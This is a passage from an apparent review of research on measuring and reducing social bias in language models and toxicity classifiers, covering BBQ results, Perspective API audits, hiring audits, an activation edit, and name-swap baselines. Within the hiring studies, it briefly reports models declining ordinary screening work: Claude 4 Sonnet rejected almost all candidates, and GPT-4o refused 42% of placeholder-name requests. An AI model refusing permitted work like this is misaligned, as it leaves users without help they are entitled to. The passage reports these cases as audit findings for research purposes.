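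Here $y^+$ is the good continuation, $y^-$ is the biased one, $\pi$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ are the probabilities under the model in training and a fixed reference model, and $\beta$ sets the scale. Training raises $r$, so it does not change the sound reasoning before that point. An extra term rewards similar values of $r$ across examples, which stops the model from improving only on the easy ones. For two examples, the similarity measure is 0.5 if their values are 4 and 0, and 1 if both are 2.

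In the last stage, the model creates its own training data. It starts from an injected stereotype, revises its answer several times, and keeps the result if the answer stops changing. A stable answer can still be wrong, and Africa and Mani found that training on a model's own consistent behaviour can strengthen a flaw. Here, the last stage made little difference, raising the average over eight tests from 80.8 to 81.7, while the first stage had raised it from 77.5 to 80.6.

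Two of the eight tests account for about two thirds of the total gain. On one, a fairness test based on credit decisions, the score rose from 52.2 to 65.8. On the other, a set of ordinary science questions, it rose from 83.7 to 93.1. The science result suggests that the training also made the model better at answering multiple-choice questions in general. The score on CrowS-Pairs, which was not in the training data, rose less, from 68.8 to 71.2.

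A check on 1,000 BBQ questions without injected bias gave a similar result. Total errors fell from 89 to 26. Errors with stereotyped reasoning fell from 26 to 6 (from 29.2% to 23.1% of all errors), and other errors fell from 63 to 20. The training reduced stereotyped reasoning, but more than two thirds of the errors it removed showed none.

### When the questions look different

High scores on BBQ may depend on its familiar format. For *Breaking the Benchmark*, Eskandari Miandoab, Kamruzzaman and colleagues (2025) took BBQ questions that can't be answered from the information given and had Gemini 2.5 Flash write new, realistic scenarios around them, with different people from the same kind of demographic category. Three other models checked that the new scenarios still didn't answer the questions. The researchers counted how often eight models gave a definite answer anyway.

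For gender, race, religion and nationality, the rate rose from 23.8% on the original questions to 54.0% when both the scenario and the question were new. For age, disability, appearance and socioeconomic status, it rose from 29.6% to 60.8%. On the first group of categories, Phi-4's rate rose from 7.2% to 63.2%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's rose only from 5.5% to 18.2%. Rewording only the question had little effect.

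The new scenarios are much longer than the originals, though Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues call the changes minimal, and some models may have lost track of what the text established. The count also includes every definite answer, whether or not it fits a stereotype. When two people reviewed a sample of the scenarios, they disagreed with the automatic check in 11% to 29% of cases. In some of these, a definite answer may have been correct.

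None of the eight models had been debiased with Open-DeBias or Self-Debias, so the study doesn't test either method. But it does show that a model can decline to guess in the short BBQ format and still guess freely in a longer text. Training a model on some BBQ questions and testing it on others would not reveal this failure.

The higher rates for age and disability also raise the question of whose biases the samples cover. Crowdworkers in North America wrote StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, so the results may reflect only the stereotypes common there, as Meade and colleagues point out. HEIMAT lets developers generate new prompts for another culture, but a language model writes them, so they may leave out stereotypes that people in that culture would recognize.

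## Audits of realistic tasks and deployed systems

Outside benchmarks, most of the evidence comes from audits, in which researchers test a finished model on a task such as screening job applicants. An audit can reveal that a model is biased, but not whether training on constructed samples helped, because developers combine many training methods and an auditor can't remove one to see what changes. Toxicity classifiers, which websites use to find abusive comments, are a partial exception because the company behind a widely used one published a controlled test of a remedy.

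### Toxicity classifiers and identity terms

Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, runs Perspective API, an online service that scores how toxic a text is. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2017), Dixon, Li and colleagues at Jigsaw studied classifiers trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Early versions gave a high toxicity score to "I am a gay man". The word "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. About 10% of comments were toxic, so more than half of those containing "gay" must have been toxic. The word was therefore a strong cue for toxicity, but it was rare, unlike the planted cues in most image benchmarks.

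To remedy this, Dixon and colleagues added harmless text containing the affected terms until the toxic share among texts with each term matched the share in the whole dataset. They took the text from Wikipedia articles and assumed that it was harmless, which a check of 1,000 samples confirmed in 99.5% of cases. They also balanced the data separately for texts of different lengths, because toxic comments tend to be short and a network could otherwise learn that "gay" is harmless only in long texts. They added 4,620 passages, and the word frequencies suggest that "gay" accounted for more than half.

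For the test, they put identity terms into templates such as "I am a ___ person, ask me anything" and "I hate all ___", which gave 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. Their main measure is

$$\sum_t\,\lvert \text{FPR}-\text{FPR}_t\rvert$$

where FPR is the share of harmless sentences that the classifier calls toxic and $\text{FPR}_t$ is the same share for sentences with the term $t$. A second measure does the same for toxic sentences that the classifier misses. The last row of the table gives the probability that a toxic comment scores higher than a harmless one, using ordinary comments.

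| Measure | Original data | Random passages added | Balancing passages added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differences in false positives | 74.13 | 77.72 | 52.94 |
| Differences in false negatives | 36.73 | 36.91 | 30.73 |
| Ranking of ordinary comments | 0.960 | 0.957 | 0.959 |

Adding random article passages did not help, so the improvement came from the terms in the added text, not from the extra data. With about 50 terms, the sum for one classifier can't be as high as 74, so the figures are probably totals across all ten training runs. If so, the average distance between a term's false positive rate and the overall rate fell from about 15 percentage points to 10, which left most of the bias in place.

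One possible reason is that articles don't read like comments, so the network may have partly learned that "gay" is harmless in encyclopedic prose. This is the same problem of recognizable constructed samples as in the worked example. The test also used terms from the researchers' own list, so it gives no evidence about groups they left out. The method is only loosely adversarial, since Dixon and colleagues used word counts to choose what to add and did not search for the classifier's current mistakes.

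Two later Google papers addressed the same problem. In *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, Garg, Limtiaco and colleagues (2019) measured how a classifier's output changes when only the identity term in a sentence changes, as when a classifier labeled "Some people are gay" toxic and "Some people are straight" harmless. In *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, Borkan (2019) introduced a large test set of real comments labeled for the identities they mention, a harder test than templates.

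### The later record of Perspective API

Dixon and colleagues tested research models, so their results don't show how much the remedy changed the public service. Audits of that service, Perspective, have had mixed results. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier set of tests, HateCheck, in which Perspective sometimes flagged harmless text about particular groups but showed no systematic bias against any of them. HateCheck did not cover dialects or implicit hate speech, which avoids slurs and often doesn't name its target.

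One audit sent more than five million queries to five commercial moderation services, including Perspective. The services often relied on group terms such as "black" to predict hate speech. They flagged too many harmless texts about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQIA+ people, as well as replies that argued against hate speech, and they missed much implicit hate speech. One would expect both errors from a classifier that relies on certain words, but adding harmless text with those words to the training data addresses only the wrongful flagging.

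*Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 241 papers that use or study Perspective. The problems it lists include flagging African-American English and reclaimed slurs too often. In one case, Perspective scored an abusive Hindi word at 0.10 and the same insult in English at 0.97. Jigsaw has not documented who labelled the training comments, so outsiders can't tell whether such gaps come from the annotators, their instructions or the choice of text.

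Jigsaw also retrained the model without announcing every update. When researchers rescored a standard collection of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 changed from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 changed the other way. The later version may have been less biased, or it may have given lower scores to everything.

Perspective's errors can also spread to other models. Some language model developers have used it to remove toxic text from their training data, which would also remove a disproportionate amount of harmless text by or about the groups it flags too often. Testing the finished model with Perspective is unlikely to reveal the problem.

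The service's last day is December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, which offers no direct help with moving to another tool. Hartmann and colleagues have saved its scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Researchers can still study those scores after the closure, but they won't be able to change a word in a sentence and see how the score changes.

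### Hiring decisions with realistic details

Earlier hiring audits, which usually changed only the name on a résumé, had found that telling the model not to discriminate was enough to remove differences by race and gender. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, confirmed this with simple prompts, then added details that a real employer might include: the company's name and location, a description of its culture from its public careers page and, in some tests, an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

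The gaps came back, reaching 12% in interview rates, although every prompt still included one of four anti-bias instructions. For Mistral Small 24B, an open model, the race gap grew from 2% to 11%. With details about Meta, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had race gaps of 6% to 9% when they answered only yes or no. The gaps disappeared when the models had to reason first, but returned when the prompt also asked for only the top 10%. (Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced Claude 4 Sonnet in that last test, because the newer model rejected almost everyone.)

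Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Removing the phrases about diversity from Meta's description of its culture made little difference. The models' written reasons never mentioned race or gender, even for 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender.

Karvonen and Marks also tested résumés that had no names but listed membership of a college's alumni network. The models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black institutions, over those from Georgetown and Emory.

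### An edit inside the model

To remove the gaps, Karvonen and Marks changed the model's activations while it read an application. At each layer, they found a direction $u$ for race and another for gender by comparing average activations, as in the edits to judges and reward models, using short, synthetic descriptions of people. They also scaled each coordinate by how much it normally varies and set the length of $u$ to 1. For each direction, the edit replaces an activation $v$ with

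$$v'=v-\big(\langle v,u\rangle-b\big)\,u$$

where $\langle v,u\rangle$ is the activation's position along $u$ and $b$ is the midpoint between the two groups' average positions. Suppose that those averages are 2 for one group and 6 for the other. The midpoint is 4, and after the edit every activation has a position of 4, whoever the candidate is. Removing the component entirely, which would set the position to 0, left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers.

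On four open models, the edit reduced the gaps to less than 1% in most settings and less than 2.5% in all. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by at most 0.5 points for two models, but by 1.1 and 3.7 points for the two Gemma 3 models. In settings without bias, average acceptance rates changed by at most 1.8%.

The edit probably held up because it removes the same signal whatever the prompt contains, whereas other details in the prompt can change the effect of an instruction not to discriminate. This works only if the model represents race in much the same way in different contexts, and the results suggest that it does. The directions came from synthetic descriptions, yet they worked on real résumés. They also reduced the gap between colleges, even though the descriptions had signalled race more directly than colleges do.

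Like those earlier edits, this one needs examples for every attribute, and the study covered only two races (Black and white) and two genders (men and women). The edit requires access to the model's internals, so an employer using GPT-4o through an online service can't apply it. Karvonen and Marks did not fine-tune a model on paired résumés, so it is unknown whether such training would remain as effective as the edit when realistic details are added.

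### The direction of the gaps

In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tested five models with prompts and résumés in Japanese. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 convert 60 American résumés to the standard Japanese format, then tested each one under 12 male and 12 female names. On a scale from 1 to 10, the versions with female names scored 0.16 points higher on average. All five models favoured women, though the difference was not statistically significant for Llama 3.3 70B. The preference also appeared in scores for fit with Japanese workplace culture, although women hold only about 11% of management posts in Japan.

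An instruction to ignore names and gender lowered the gap only to 0.14 points, a change that could be due to chance. Removing the names eliminated almost all of the gap, but this was guaranteed because the names were the only difference between the two versions. Real résumés may contain other signs of gender. Replacing the name with a placeholder also led GPT-4o to refuse 42% of those requests.

The direction of a model's bias can depend on the question. Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, asked seven models to act as a hiring manager for 120 résumés. The models, which include GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three versions of LLaMA 2, are old because the study grew out of a 2024 thesis. Overall, women were 14% more likely than men with the same résumé to get the job, and the models rated them as better qualified. But five of the seven models offered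 women less pay. The largest gap was in consulting, where Mistral offered women 89 cents for every dollar it offered men. Across all industries, the gap was under 3 cents.

A developer who built training examples only from hiring decisions would miss the pay gap, or might even widen it by teaching the model to favour women less generally. Gerszberg and colleagues tried prompts that asked for reasons or added a statement about diversity and fairness, but neither consistently reduced bias. Asking for reasons also made the models 15% to 40% less likely to hire anyone. However, the study's measure of bias depends on how statistically significant a gap is, so with a large sample it hardly distinguishes a small gap from a large one.

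Another type of audit compares real applicants. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025), a study from the hiring-software company Eightfold, removed names and other personal details from about 10,000 applications and measured how often each group scored at or above a model's median. The impact ratio is the lowest group's rate divided by the highest group's, and US regulators treat a value below 0.8 as a warning sign. By race, the ratio was 0.96 for Eightfold's model and between 0.64 and 0.81 for nine general-purpose models. GPT-4o scored 68.5% of white applicants and 65.9% of Black applicants at or above its median, a gap in the opposite direction from the name-swap tests.

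This doesn't contradict Karvonen and Marks, because the applicants in each group had different résumés and applied for different jobs. Some of the gap may reflect relevant differences between the groups. Eightfold also has a stake in the result, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of its model's built-in safeguards from the effect of training on real hiring data.

None of these audits can show why the models favour one group. Hoffstedde and colleagues note that training on human feedback may have overcorrected for older patterns that favoured men. That would resemble the worked example with too many conflicting samples, but they couldn't test it in their study. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) found that tuning models to follow instructions only partly reduced gender bias on a stereotype benchmark. They, too, could only suggest that examples meant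 to reduce bias were responsible for the reduction. Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026) showed in *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* that bias can also enter a model through synthetic training data that looks innocuous. Samples built to counter known biases may miss it.

### The baseline for a name-swap test

A model may change its answer after a name swap because it is sensitive to any change in wording. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of cases. When they reworded one sentence without changing its meaning, the model changed its answer in 14.1% of cases. The difference is not statistically significant, so the 14.9% figure alone is not evidence of gender bias.

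Yang and colleagues therefore recommend comparing every swap with a neutral rewording that changes about the same share of the text. On one type of question about patient care, Llama 3.1 8B changed 6% of its answers when a rewording altered 5% of the text and 14% when it altered 60%. A name swap changes very little text, so comparing it with a heavy rewording could hide a real bias.

An audit needs to measure how much a model's answers change when a question is reworded, as well as when the same question is repeated. In a reanalysis of a study on patient care, 14 of 24 effects were larger than the model's random variation between runs, but 12 of those 14 were no larger than the effect of rewording. Overall, only 5 of 120 tests showed a significant effect beyond that of rewording. All five involved more expressive language, and none involved gender.

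The direction of the changes also matters. Suppose that swapping male names for female ones changes 15 of 100 hiring decisions, and a neutral rewording changes 14. If 13 of the 15 changes favour women, while the 14 are evenly split, the model has a clear preference for women even though the totals are almost equal.

Yang and colleagues measure such preferences using the model's probabilities as well as its final answers. They gave Qwen3-32B short biographies and asked whether each person was a professor or a nurse. Making the person female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, which would reduce a probability of 50% to 38%. The model was usually so certain that this shift rarely changed its answer. Swapping the gender changed only 0.7 percentage points more answers than rewording did, so the bias would have looked negligible from changed answers alone.

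Random sensitivity to wording is less of a problem for the hiring audits by Karvonen and Marks and by Hoffstedde and colleagues than for a count of changed answers, because the audits measure which group benefits. Such sensitivity would not consistently favour women across models. A neutral comparison, such as swapping one name for another typical of the same group, would still strengthen their results.

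Yang and colleagues also reanalysed DiscrimEval, the collection of synthetic scenarios from which Karvonen and Marks took their directions for race and gender. On two Llama models, none of 14 demographic differences was significantly larger than the effect of rewording, although some looked large on their own. This doesn't prove that the differences are absent, because the benchmark has only 70 scenarios and rewording sometimes slightly changes a scenario's meaning, which makes the comparison stricter than intended.

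The same baseline is useful for judging debiasing methods. If training makes a model less sensitive to all changes in wording, the model will change fewer answers after a name swap, even if it still prefers the same group. Developers can check for this by measuring the effect of neutral rewording before and after training, much as Chua and colleagues did with reworded questions.

### Fine-tuning on rational forecasts

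Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning*, report a related success without an adversary. Their target is extrapolation bias, the tendency to expect recent trends to continue. They first tested Qwen3-32B on simulated series in which each value is

$$x_t=\rho\,x_{t-1}+\varepsilon_t$$

where $\varepsilon_t$ is random noise and $\rho$ determines how much of the previous value carries over. If the last value was 30, the best forecast is 0 when $\rho=0$, 24 when $\rho=0.8$ and 30 when $\rho=1$. The last value is therefore an irrelevant cue only in the first case. In the others, the model should use it, but not too much.

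The training set had about 30,000 examples across six values of $\rho$, and the target for each example was the best possible forecast. The model did not receive $\rho$ and had to estimate from 40 past values how much weight to give the latest one. Gao and colleagues did not select examples that the model got wrong. They fine-tuned a small set of added parameters, at a total cost of a few hundred dollars.

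A regression of the forecast error on the model's latest forecast revision measures overreaction. A coefficient of −0.456 means that when the model raises a forecast by 10 points, the outcome is on average 4.6 points lower than forecast. For stocks, the measure is the weight the forecast gives to the most recent month's return.

| Version of the model | Overreaction, $\rho=0$ | Overreaction, $\rho=1$ | Weight on last month's stock return |
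|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −0.456 | −0.260 | 0.394 |
| Told to be a rational investor | −0.472 | −0.255 | 0.430 |
| Warned about extrapolation | −0.438 | −0.150 | 0.234 |
| Fine-tuned | −0.073 | −0.027 | −0.120 |

After fine-tuning, overreaction in the simulated series was no longer statistically significant for any value of $\rho$. As in the hiring audits, instructions reduced the bias much less than fine-tuning did. The test series were new but came from the same six processes as the training series, so this result doesn't show whether the correction carries over to other kinds of data.

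The stock test doesn't show that either, because it used separate training data. Gao and colleagues trained on returns from 2001 to 2011 and tested on 2016 to 2024, using S&P 500 companies without their names or the dates. Nobody knows the best possible forecast of a stock's return, so they used the return that followed as the target. These targets are much noisier than those in the simulation, and the model also learns any pattern peculiar to the training years.

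The weight on last month's return went from 0.394 to −0.120, so the model now predicts slightly worse returns for recent winners. Gao and colleagues attribute this to a real tendency of monthly returns to reverse. The negative weight is right if returns kept reversing that strongly in the test years, but an overcorrection if the reversal was weaker. The weight alone can't show which is true, because it describes how the model forms its forecasts, not how accurate they are.
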